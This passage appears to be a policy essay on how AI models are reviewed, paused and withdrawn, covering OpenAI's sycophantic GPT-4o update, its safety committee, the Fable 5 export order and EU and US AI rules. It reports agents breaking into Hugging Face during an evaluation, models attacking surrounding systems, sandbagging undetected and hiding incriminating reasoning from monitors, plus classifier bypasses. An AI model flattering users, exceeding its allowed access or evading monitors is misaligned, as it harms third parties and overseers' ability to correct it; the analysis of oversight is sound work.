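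The problem began in training, when OpenAI scores a model's answers using several reward signals and makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

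The review then had four parts:

- Automated tests measured skills such as mathematics and coding, as well as general behaviour. The results generally looked good.
- Experienced staff talked to the model, a step OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.
- Safety tests, which could block a launch, looked mostly for help the model might give to malicious users. None measured sycophancy.
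- A small number of real users tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares their reactions with those of people using the old one. They seemed to like it.

OpenAI chose the favourable measurements over the testers' impressions and launched the update. It now says that this was "the wrong call".

The measurements were weaker evidence than they seemed, because users' approval had helped to make the model flattering and the A/B test then measured users' approval again. A flattering model should do well on such a test. The testers were the only people in the process whose judgement did not depend on enjoying the answers, but they had no figures to weigh against the other results. Although the update had not yet been released and nobody would have missed it, OpenAI in effect required the testers to prove that it was bad.

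OpenAI corrected the mistake quickly. It had begun the release on Thursday 24 April, and by Sunday its staff could see something was wrong. That night they changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Because the company still had the old version and nobody had used the new one for more than a few days, withdrawing the new one caused almost no disruption.

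OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was a tester's impression. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates first. The promise matters more, because it gives testers a power they lacked in April, and volunteers might well have liked the flattering version too.

### Removing GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. According to OpenAI (2026), some of them wanted more time to move creative work to another model, and preferred the way GPT-4o talked. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that some people had grown attached to the model.

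OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August because it had a replacement, so the protest did not overturn a safety decision. But a reviewer who wanted to withdraw the model on safety grounds would have faced opposition from the same users. They were losing a model that many had talked to every day for more than a year, whereas in April they had lost only a four-day-old version and got back the one they knew.

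Attachment of this kind creates a problem that did not arise with Shoreham's steel or TSA's scanners. OpenAI had listed emotional over-reliance among the safety concerns that the April update raised. A reviewer should worry most about the people who rely on a model most heavily, but removing it will also hurt them most. In the threshold model, their reliance raises both the expected harm and the withdrawal cost, so growing evidence of harm need not bring the reviewer closer to removing the product.

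OpenAI eventually overcame this problem by waiting. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and this time it did. By then, only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day. That share understates the remaining demand, since only paying subscribers had regained access to the model, and 0.1% of ChatGPT's users could still be hundreds of thousands of people. Yet most users had moved to newer models, and the rest had two weeks' notice.

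The delay gave users six more months with GPT-4o. That is a reasonable amount of time for gently retiring an outdated product, but a long time to keep a dangerous one in use. The retirement also applied only to ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, developers could still reach the model through the company's programming interface and build it into their own products.

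### The Safety and Security Committee

Two groups at OpenAI now review whether a model is safe to release. The first is the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of senior staff. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for catastrophic risks, this group recommends what safeguards a model needs, and the company's leaders then decide whether to release it. The second is the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board, which can overrule those leaders.

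OpenAI created the committee in May 2024 with Altman as a member, and made it independent of management that September, when he left it. The Decoder listed four members at that point:

- Zico Kolter, the chair, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University
- Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora
- Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general
- Nicole Seligman, formerly general counsel of Sony

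Senior managers brief the committee on the safety tests for major models, and the committee can delay a release until they have dealt with its concerns.

The committee's position became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit. OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object. Both supervise charities, and Delaware's also represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. Because the attorneys general could still block the change, they were in a strong position to ask for conditions.

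Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee belongs to the nonprofit and has an "effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security. The committee can halt a release even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) sets out matching terms. Fortune (2025) observed that these terms gave Kolter's post new significance.

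The agreements also require directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they make safety decisions. US law put the Atomic Energy Commission under a similar restriction when it licensed finished reactors. Justice Douglas doubted that officials could ignore the money already spent, and outsiders would find it hard to check whether OpenAI's directors had ignored shareholders' interests.

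The only public evidence that the committee has used its power is Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial on 12 May 2026. He said that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He also said that the committee had at other times asked for more information before its final review, which had also delayed models, and that nobody had pushed back. He did not name the models, and the public does not know how long the delays lasted or what prompted them.

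The testimony is good evidence that the committee does more than advise. But the lack of resistance could mean that OpenAI's managers accept its authority or that it hasn't yet asked for anything expensive. A delay of a few days before an announcement would test that authority much less than an order to withdraw a model with millions of users.

It is unclear whether the committee could order OpenAI to withdraw a model already on sale. Both agreements let the committee require measures "up to and including halting the release" of a model, but neither mentions withdrawing one afterward. A lawyer could argue that a general power to require safety measures also covers withdrawal, but the attorneys general described the committee's strongest power as one it uses before release.

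In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed what was known about OpenAI's compliance. It is a campaign by advocacy groups that regard the restructuring as a major loss for the public.

| Condition agreed in October 2025 | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Committee belongs to the nonprofit | Still does |
| Contract gives it a right of approval | Contract not public |
| Chair sits only on the nonprofit's board | Kolter still does |
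| A second director sits only on that board by late October 2026 | Nobody named yet |
| Corporation supplies the staff and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs | No sign of dedicated staff for oversight |
| Corporation publishes a yearly report on its mission | First report not yet due |

Every director except Kolter sat on both boards, so the other committee members also had duties to the corporation whose releases they were judging. All the members are part-time. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was explaining why the nonprofit employs no safety researchers, which is a sensible arrangement. But without its own staff, the committee has to rely on the corporation's tests and its description of them, much as the Commonwealth Ombudsman relied on the departments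 behind Robodebt.

### Models at work before release

A company can use a model long before releasing it. Its engineers may have the model write code, which is known as internal deployment, and its researchers may let it act on company computers during training and tests. A committee that reviews releases may therefore examine a model before customers use it, but after it could already have affected other people.

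Charlotte Stix and colleagues drew attention to this gap in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), arguing that the most advanced systems will be used first inside the companies that build them. They were especially concerned about models that do AI research, because a model with hidden aims might influence its successors before anyone outside knew it existed. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) addresses what companies should tell outsiders about such use.

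*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that companies often improve a released product after the public notices a problem. With the GPT-4o update, for example, OpenAI learned from users' reactions within three days. A model that only staff can use gets no such public scrutiny. The paper also argues that internal use comes "upstream" of release, because a company that uses its best model to speed up research is already deciding what it will release next and how soon. It adds that rules may not clearly cover internal models, that a single assessment soon goes out of date as a model changes, and that regulators know much less about these models than their developers do.

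When a company uses a new model internally first, fewer people are exposed to it, and the company can switch it off without asking customers. OpenAI says using its model GPT-6 Astra internally helped it design the safeguards for the public version. These advantages depend on somebody watching the model and being ready to stop it.

In July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating the cybersecurity skills of its agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, when the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by the evaluation organisation METR, describes a hack that the agents coordinated over several days.

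The agents were taking a test, so a review of a public release would have come too late to protect Hugging Face. OpenAI did have a chance to stop them. According to Not For Private Gain's summary of the company's own findings, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". The company's automated monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, were not running on these evaluations. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated monitoring on the internal uses and training runs it considered most dangerous.

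That was a reasonable way to spend a limited budget, but it left the company's attention on the places where it already expected danger.

### Checks before internal use

After the break-in, OpenAI paused one stage of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and it delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Some research tasks stayed paused until staff moved them to more secure computers. OpenAI says the new security requirements brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

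Unlike a withdrawal of GPT-4o, these pauses took nothing away from the public, so no users campaigned against them. They did set back OpenAI, which was competing with other laboratories and had its own reasons to restart quickly. The pauses are therefore fairly good evidence that a company can stop a running system when it is alarmed enough. But they came after the agents had attacked another company, and OpenAI decided for itself when to resume.

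OpenAI's monitors now cover all training and evaluation in which its more capable models use tools. If they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. Those teams are now supposed to pause the model's work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

On 27 June, by contrast, the evaluation had continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, doubt is a reason to stop. A person still has to act, and a company that has many false alarms may be tempted to loosen the rule. OpenAI also estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers.

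The company added an earlier check for Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity skill in the Preparedness Framework. With the right tools, a model at that level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report on the model, describes two new stages before staff could use Astra widely as a coding agent. Astra first had to pass tests of whether it stays within its instructions and respects security limits, and failure would block internal use. OpenAI then limited access for an initial period. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary issued with the release, also lists the blocking tests among its main precautions.

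These checks move the veto earlier, when withdrawing the model would disrupt little because staff have not yet built their work around it and can continue with the old one. However, some work with Astra was already under way when OpenAI introduced the new safeguards, so the checks did not govern all of its development, and the company had to pause the work that did not comply.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test based on the July break-in. Researchers gave models very difficult or impossible security tasks and watched whether the models would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. This difference makes the test useful to a reviewer, who could plausibly have used it to stop the earlier model.

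OpenAI warns that seeing no failures in its tests does not prove that Astra is reliable elsewhere, partly because a model may recognise that it is being evaluated. When researchers told Astra to do badly on purpose without being caught, it escaped detection. OpenAI also found Astra harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, because it is better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating. A blocking test is unreliable if the company cannot tell whether a model is only behaving well because it is being tested.

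The reviewers also lacked a settled standard. The Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, requires safeguards during development for any model at the Critical level but leaves the details for later. Not For Private Gain complains that OpenAI therefore chose Astra's safeguards "at the moment of need". OpenAI would probably answer that it could not have written good rules in 2025 for dangers it discovered in 2026, and it has promised to revise the framework. Even so, staff who write the standard while colleagues wait to use the model are under pressure to write one the model can meet.

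OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks before releasing it on 3 September. *Path to Astra* presents the delay as the company's own decision and does not mention the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, but has not said whether the committee knew about the earlier warning signs. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's findings. In this case, three METR investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI after the attack was over.

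## Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6: US government review after and before release

OpenAI's directors and staff review its models. In June 2026 the US government began its own review, which AI companies could decline. Ten days later the Commerce Department used its existing export control powers to force a newly released model off the market. By the end of the month, OpenAI had launched a model only to customers that officials had approved.

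### A voluntary review

The review comes from an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June. The order is mainly about cybersecurity. The newest AI models can find flaws in software, which helps both the engineers who repair them and the criminals who exploit them. The order gave several departments 60 days to prepare classified tests of such abilities and set a threshold for them. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models".

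The departments also had to design a voluntary framework that lets a developer give the government up to 30 days to examine a covered model before any other trusted partner receives it. Officials help choose those partners. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that a draft in May allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials had wanted 14. Thirty days is about four times as long as OpenAI reportedly spent testing GPT-4o for catastrophic risks.

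The order states that nothing in its section on the framework authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limit applies only to that section, and a later section preserves every power that agencies already hold by law, including the Commerce Department's power to control exports.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use and had strict classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that use it to defend software against attack.

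Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to get round Fable 5's safeguards, and that none of them found a method that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks. *License to Model* (2026), a briefing by the law firm HSF Kramer, notes that Anthropic had also worked with officials to reduce the risks.

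Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower way round the safeguards, and the government learned of their report. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order that required a licence before it could give any foreign national access to either model, even one who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone's access to both. Its other models stayed available (Fortune, 2026).

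According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a second letter from the department on 26 June exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. It did not exempt anyone for Fable 5. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and the public could use Fable 5 again on 1 July.

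Mythos 5 came back first, although it had fewer safeguards. It went to a known group, which Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts at over 100 US companies and federal agencies, whereas nobody could say who all of Fable 5's users were. Treating the models separately let the department give Mythos 5 back to organisations that protect power grids and similar systems while it was still arguing with Anthropic about Fable 5, the public version. California's DMV made a similar choice when it banned Waymo from freeways but not from city streets.

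### Recklessness or a false alarm

Officials said little in public about why they had acted. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports that an unnamed senior official said Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust, so the complaint was partly about how the company had reacted to the warning. Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Those requests presumably came before the order, since there was nothing left to withdraw afterwards.

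Anthropic replied that the Amazon researchers had found nothing dangerous. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes giving the same problems to weaker models. Many of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws as Fable 5. In one case Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too. If these results are right, the suspension barely hindered attackers, because they could have used another model.

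The Amazon finding may still have mattered, more as a warning about the safeguards than for what it produced. Researchers had got past them within days, and someone else might soon have found a wider gap. Anthropic describes the model behind those safeguards as better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled people.

Anthropic says it planned for small failures by setting its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who gets slightly past them reaches only harmless help. It made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and it believes that every bypass reported by the end of June fell within it. Anthropic also says that testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

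Anthropic has given the better evidence about what the bypass revealed, but it ran the comparison itself and badly needed a favorable result. Its account also doesn't address the official's complaint about trust, which more tests of the model could not have settled.

### Doubts about the law

The Commerce Department did not publish its order, so three days later the lawyer Brian Egan had to infer its legal basis in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. He pointed to a 2018 statute that lets the department tell a company privately that certain exports need a licence. The department had often sent letters of this kind to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment about particular customers in China. Egan therefore did not consider the type of letter new, but he called the breadth of this one unprecedented because it covered every foreign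 national in the world.

Egan also asked why the department had singled out Anthropic. In February the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco*, a commentary from a free-market think tank, explains that Anthropic had refused to loosen contract terms barring the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Some observers suspected that the government was punishing the company. An order with published reasons could have answered that suspicion.

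Mayer Brown later set out the two legal grounds that the letter gave. One lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The firm accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual reason to worry about foreign intelligence services, but it had several doubts about the rest:

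- The department had apparently never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, as opposed to its code or its weights, the numbers that a model learns in training.
- The department had held since 2009 that remote use was not an export, and a bill in Congress would give it power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power.
- The provisions on military intelligence name particular countries, whereas the order covered foreigners of every nationality, whatever they were using the model for.

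The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, quotes Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel's broader objection that export rules fit AI models badly. The rules suit a company that passes fixed information to a customer it knows, but an AI model produces new answers without limit, potentially for anonymous users anywhere.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that it exceeded the department's powers. But the department lifted the controls after 18 days, so a judge had little left to strike down, as in the cases over EPA's interim rules and the tests at Shoreham. The department's November rule on remote access to chips was at least public, so exporters could read what it required.

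### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic trained one new classifier, which blocks the method in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, an older model answers instead. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. This was a small change compared with the suspension, which affected a product that Anthropic described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

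Anthropic's promises about future models could have a larger effect. It promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to provide engineers and computing power to help, and to tell officials quickly about significant bypasses. This extends an arrangement with government testers that was already nearly two years old. Earlier access also means that more of the argument about a model takes place before anyone relies on it.

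The dispute also showed that nobody had agreed how serious a bypass must be before a government should act. Anthropic has begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on four things: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon finding would presumably score low on going beyond existing tools, because weaker models could do the same work. With a shared scale, the two sides could have discussed the bypass's severity in June instead of each other's conduct. However, the named companies drafting it all sell AI models or access to them, so they have an interest in a scale that seldom leads to a model being withdrawn.

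### GPT-5.6: approval one customer at a time

While Fable 5 was still suspended, OpenAI was preparing to launch its GPT-5.6 models, which it had been showing to officials for about a month. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices had asked the company to release the models first to a small set of government-approved partners. According to Axios, the US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its launch.

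OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it released the models to about 20 companies. The limit covered all three versions, from Sol, the most powerful, to Luna, the cheapest. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the company had thought it might have to stagger the release but had not expected officials to approve each customer. OpenAI objected in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) to making the arrangement a "long-term default", saying it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer networks. The company said it was cooperating because this was the best way to get to a wider release within weeks.

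Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 7 July that the administration had approved the wider release, and Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) described the public launch two days later.

Sam Altman told CNBC that officials "would test and find things". OpenAI fixed some of them, defended others as good behaviour, and made "many changes" during the talks. Smillie (2026) notes in *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.* that Altman did not say what the changes were.

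OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), dated 26 June, opens with the five most important things to know about the models. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, lists six. The new item says that OpenAI is taking a more conservative approach. Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models, and they sometimes hinder legitimate users.

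This is weak evidence that the government's review made the safeguards stricter. The tenfold figure compares Sol with previous models, not with the version that 20 companies had used since June. OpenAI had already warned in June that the safeguards might block some legitimate work, and the new item doesn't mention US officials. Other testers included Britain's AI Security Institute, which found broad ways past the cybersecurity safeguards in every round. OpenAI could have tightened the safeguards in response to any of these testers, or for its own reasons.

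### The two cases compared

| | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When the government stepped in | Three days after release | Before release |
| Form | Binding order | Request |
| Effect | Nobody could use it for 19 days | About 20 approved companies could use it for the first 13 days |
| Known changes | One new classifier and more harmless requests blocked | "Many changes", not described |
| Promises about later models | Earlier and wider government access | Work with officials on a repeatable process |

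The order against Fable 5 was much more disruptive than the limit on GPT-5.6. Customers had begun work with Fable 5 and lost it on a Friday evening without warning, whereas most of OpenAI's customers only had to wait for a model they had never used. But the limit also took GPT-5.6 away from a few testers, who can come to depend on a model before its official release. Theo Browne, who runs a chatbot company and had been testing the model, complained publicly about losing access in a post quoted by Axios.

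Officials had strong leverage in both cases. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove points out that investors would worry about a government that could switch off the company's models at will. OpenAI was also planning to list its shares, and had just seen the government switch off a competitor's models. OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary (Fortune, 2026), and legally it was, but the government's request carried more weight because it came two weeks after the order to Anthropic.

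The public learned more about the changes to Fable 5 than about those to GPT-5.6. Anthropic had to explain to its customers why Fable 5 had become unavailable and why it was safe to bring back, so it published a timeline and described the new classifier. OpenAI had less to explain because it hadn't taken a model away from the public. A quiet negotiation before release disrupts fewer people but leaves outsiders with less evidence about whether the review worked. In both cases, most of that evidence comes from the companies, since officials published no standard that either model had to meet.

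These differences can't all be attributed to timing. The administration had been in conflict with Anthropic for months and was on better terms with OpenAI. The models had different abilities, and officials had learned from the trouble over Fable 5 by the time they handled GPT-5.6. With only one case of each kind, nobody can separate these influences. There is also no evidence that either intervention prevented an attack, because nobody knows what hackers would have done with the models in those weeks.

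A review of customers can also miss what a company does with its own models. One day after the limited release of GPT-5.6 began, OpenAI staff saw no need to stop the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Officials were deciding which companies could use GPT-5.6, but this gave them no control over OpenAI's own experiments.

### From August to December

The June order gave the departments until the beginning of August to design the voluntary framework. They finalised it that month but had still not published it in September. A published test of hacking skill could help attackers, and developers could train their models to pass it, so there are good reasons to keep the tests secret. Those reasons do not apply to the rest of the framework, such as how long a review lasts, who decides and what happens when a model does badly. Customers, rival companies and courts could learn these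 things without seeing any test questions.

US officials also continued to help decide who received new models early, and there was a request that American testers examine them before Britain's AI Security Institute did. This makes sense from the government's point of view, because its officials would have to answer for an attack that used an American model. But the British institute had tested both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 before their public release, and OpenAI's safety report describes its findings in some detail. If companies keep their launch dates and the Americans go first, the British testers will have less time. The public could then lose one of its few sources of evidence from outside the United States.

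On 29 September, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, a set of voluntary commitments that makes the companies responsible for more of the checking. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

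Outside auditors could provide an independent check on companies such as OpenAI, whose safety committee relies on the company's own tests. They could check, for example, whether monitoring was running where the company said it was. But the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, and without a standard, an auditor can describe a company's controls but can't easily fail them. The companies will also choose and presumably pay their auditors, as companies do with financial auditors. The accord is voluntary, so it gives the government no means of enforcement beyond those it had in June.

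### Can a voluntary review be a veto?

R Street argues that the order against Fable 5 was the mandatory preclearance that the President had disclaimed ten days earlier, with even less procedure. That description fits GPT-5.6 better, because OpenAI's customers needed clearance before they could use the new model, whereas Fable 5 was already on sale when the government acted. The President legally kept his promise, since it covered only the voluntary framework, but that would do little to reassure a company deciding whether to cooperate.

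The order against Fable 5 was a veto while it lasted. It took effect at once, and Anthropic had to satisfy the government before the model could return. Even Anthropic's own foreign employees lost access. Few of the reviewers in earlier cases had so much power over a running system. The closest comparison is California's DMV, but a company it suspends can read the possible grounds in published rules and ask for a prompt hearing, and Anthropic could do neither.

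The government could accept the consequences of using this power partly because they were mild. Fable 5 was three days old, and customers could go back to the models they had used the week before, so the withdrawal cost in the threshold model was low. It would be much higher for a model that hospitals and banks had relied on for a year, and neither case shows whether officials would act in that situation.

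The veto also worked partly by accident. The order restricted only foreign nationals, but it stopped Fable 5 completely because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals. A company with reliable nationality checks could keep serving Americans under the same order.

A hypothetical example shows how such a power can support a voluntary review. Suppose an order would keep a company's model off the market for 19 days and break commitments to customers, which would hurt the company as much as another 10 days off the market. The total loss would equal 29 days. If the company thinks that ignoring a request to delay carries a 50% chance of such an order, its expected loss from ignoring the request is 14.5 days, so it will accept a delay of 13 days but refuse one of 30. If a court casts doubt on the power and the chance falls to 20%, the expected loss falls to 5.8 days, and the company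 will accept only a delay shorter than that.

On this reasoning, officials can obtain short delays and moderate conditions without proving anything in public, as they did with OpenAI. Stopping a model permanently would be much harder. A company that stood to lose the whole product would have a strong reason to go to court, where the government would have to defend a new reading of export law. A long suspension also becomes harder to maintain over time. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Michael Aaron Cody, 2026) argues that the controls on Fable 5 were difficult to sustain while comparable abilities remained available elsewhere. The department may instead have lifted them because it had the promises it wanted. It has not published its reasons, so either explanation is possible.

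Some critics of the order want the government to have a veto governed by clear law. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises an argument by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein that the United States has enormous power over frontier AI and no coherent legal standard for when to use it. On the night it shut Fable 5 down, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a clear and fair process set by statute. Congress is considering bills that would create one. A published standard would prevent officials from acting on a loss of trust alone. It would also let them block a dangerous model permanently and expect a court to uphold the decision.

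## What AI laws and bills let a reviewer do, and when

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law against Claude Fable 5 because no US statute let it decide whether an AI model was safe enough to sell. Rules written specifically for AI differ on whether anyone must examine a system before people use it, whether anyone can stop it, and how to treat systems that were already in use when the rules began. The European Union exempts many of these older systems, while the US government told its own agencies to bring theirs up to standard by a deadline or switch them off.

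### Europe's exemption for older systems

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as ranking job applicants or assessing whether someone should get a loan, or because it is a safety part of a product such as a lift or medical device. A company that sells a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable training data, document how it works and make sure people can oversee it. The company must also check that the system meets these requirements before selling it. For hiring and loan software, the company does this check itself, so no outsider has to examine the system.

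*Article 111, EU AI Act* (2024) originally exempted most high-risk systems that companies had put on the market before 2 August 2026, unless their design changed significantly afterwards. Even older systems have to comply by 2 August 2030 if they are intended for public authorities. The Act's bans and other laws, such as those on discrimination, still apply to exempt systems.

According to the Act's preamble, the exemption is meant to give companies legal certainty and time to adapt, and to avoid disrupting the market or interrupting the use of existing systems (European Union, 2024). Such disruption amounts to the withdrawal cost in the threshold model. Legislators assumed that this cost was high for older systems in general, without examining any particular one.

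In July 2026 the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the law to postpone the high-risk requirements. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use and on 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The amendment also moved the exemption's cut-off, so companies have 16 more months to launch exempt hiring software, for example, and two more years to launch an exempt product component.

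Legislators said they gave companies more time because technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. Without standards, companies would have spent more on working out how to comply. That is a good reason for the delay, but it doesn't explain why a system launched during the delay should stay exempt afterwards.

Suppose two companies sell private employers software that ranks job applicants in the same way. Company A makes its first sale on 15 November 2027 and Company B on 15 December 2027. Company B has to meet all the requirements, but Company A may never have to. Under the original cut-off, both would have had to comply, because both made their first sales after 2 August 2026.

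Company A can also keep selling its software to new customers. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, which reproduces the legislators' reasons, the date of the first sale determines whether every later copy of the same type and model is exempt. A copy that Company A sells in 2031 will therefore be exempt if the design hasn't changed.

The exemption gives Company A a reason to launch before December 2027 and to avoid major redesigns afterwards, including some that would make the software safer. But companies update software often, and Company A may need a redesign to keep up with its competitors. How long most exemptions last will depend on which updates count as significant.

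Legislators could have set a deadline for older systems instead, as they did elsewhere in Article 111. Companies with general-purpose AI models on the market before 2 August 2025 must make them comply with the Act by 2 August 2027. Many people and businesses rely on those models, so fear of disruption alone doesn't explain a permanent exemption for hiring software.

The 2026 amendments also strengthened the EU's AI Office. It now supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. If the Act requires an outside assessment of one of these systems, the Office is responsible for the tests before the system goes on sale. It can also have a system withdrawn later.

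A company that ignores the Office's orders faces a penalty of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. For a company with a turnover of €36.5 billion a year, the penalty could reach €5 million a day, compared with the €15,000 a day Ireland paid over the Derrybrien wind farm. The Office must also publish its decisions against companies, whereas the Commerce Department kept its order against Fable 5 private. But the Office cannot withdraw a system for failing requirements from which the system is exempt.

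### US agencies' own AI: comply or stop

In a 2024 memorandum, the White House budget office told federal agencies to adopt minimum safeguards for their riskier AI or stop using it. The deadline was 1 December 2024, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, though agencies could ask for up to another year. On 3 April 2025 the Trump administration replaced the memorandum with Vought's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which kept many of the safeguards and gave agencies another 365 days.

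The 2025 memorandum applies to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before deployment and assess its likely effects. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review that assessment. The agency must then monitor the system and, where appropriate, let affected people appeal to a human. If a system lacks these safeguards, the agency "must safely discontinue use" of it.

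An agency that does nothing therefore has to switch its system off, whereas a European company can keep selling an older system without taking any action. But an agency can avoid stopping by deciding that its system is not high-impact, or by calling it a small pilot. Its chief AI officer can also waive a safeguard, for instance because it would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", which lets the agency argue that it can't do without the system. However, the officer has to give reasons in writing, publish a summary and confirm the waiver every year.

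The memorandum also excludes software that only follows rules written by people. It would not have covered Robodebt.

FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* covers the April 2026 deadline. The news site asked 28 agencies what they had done and checked their published lists of AI systems.

| Result at the deadline | Examples |
|---|---|
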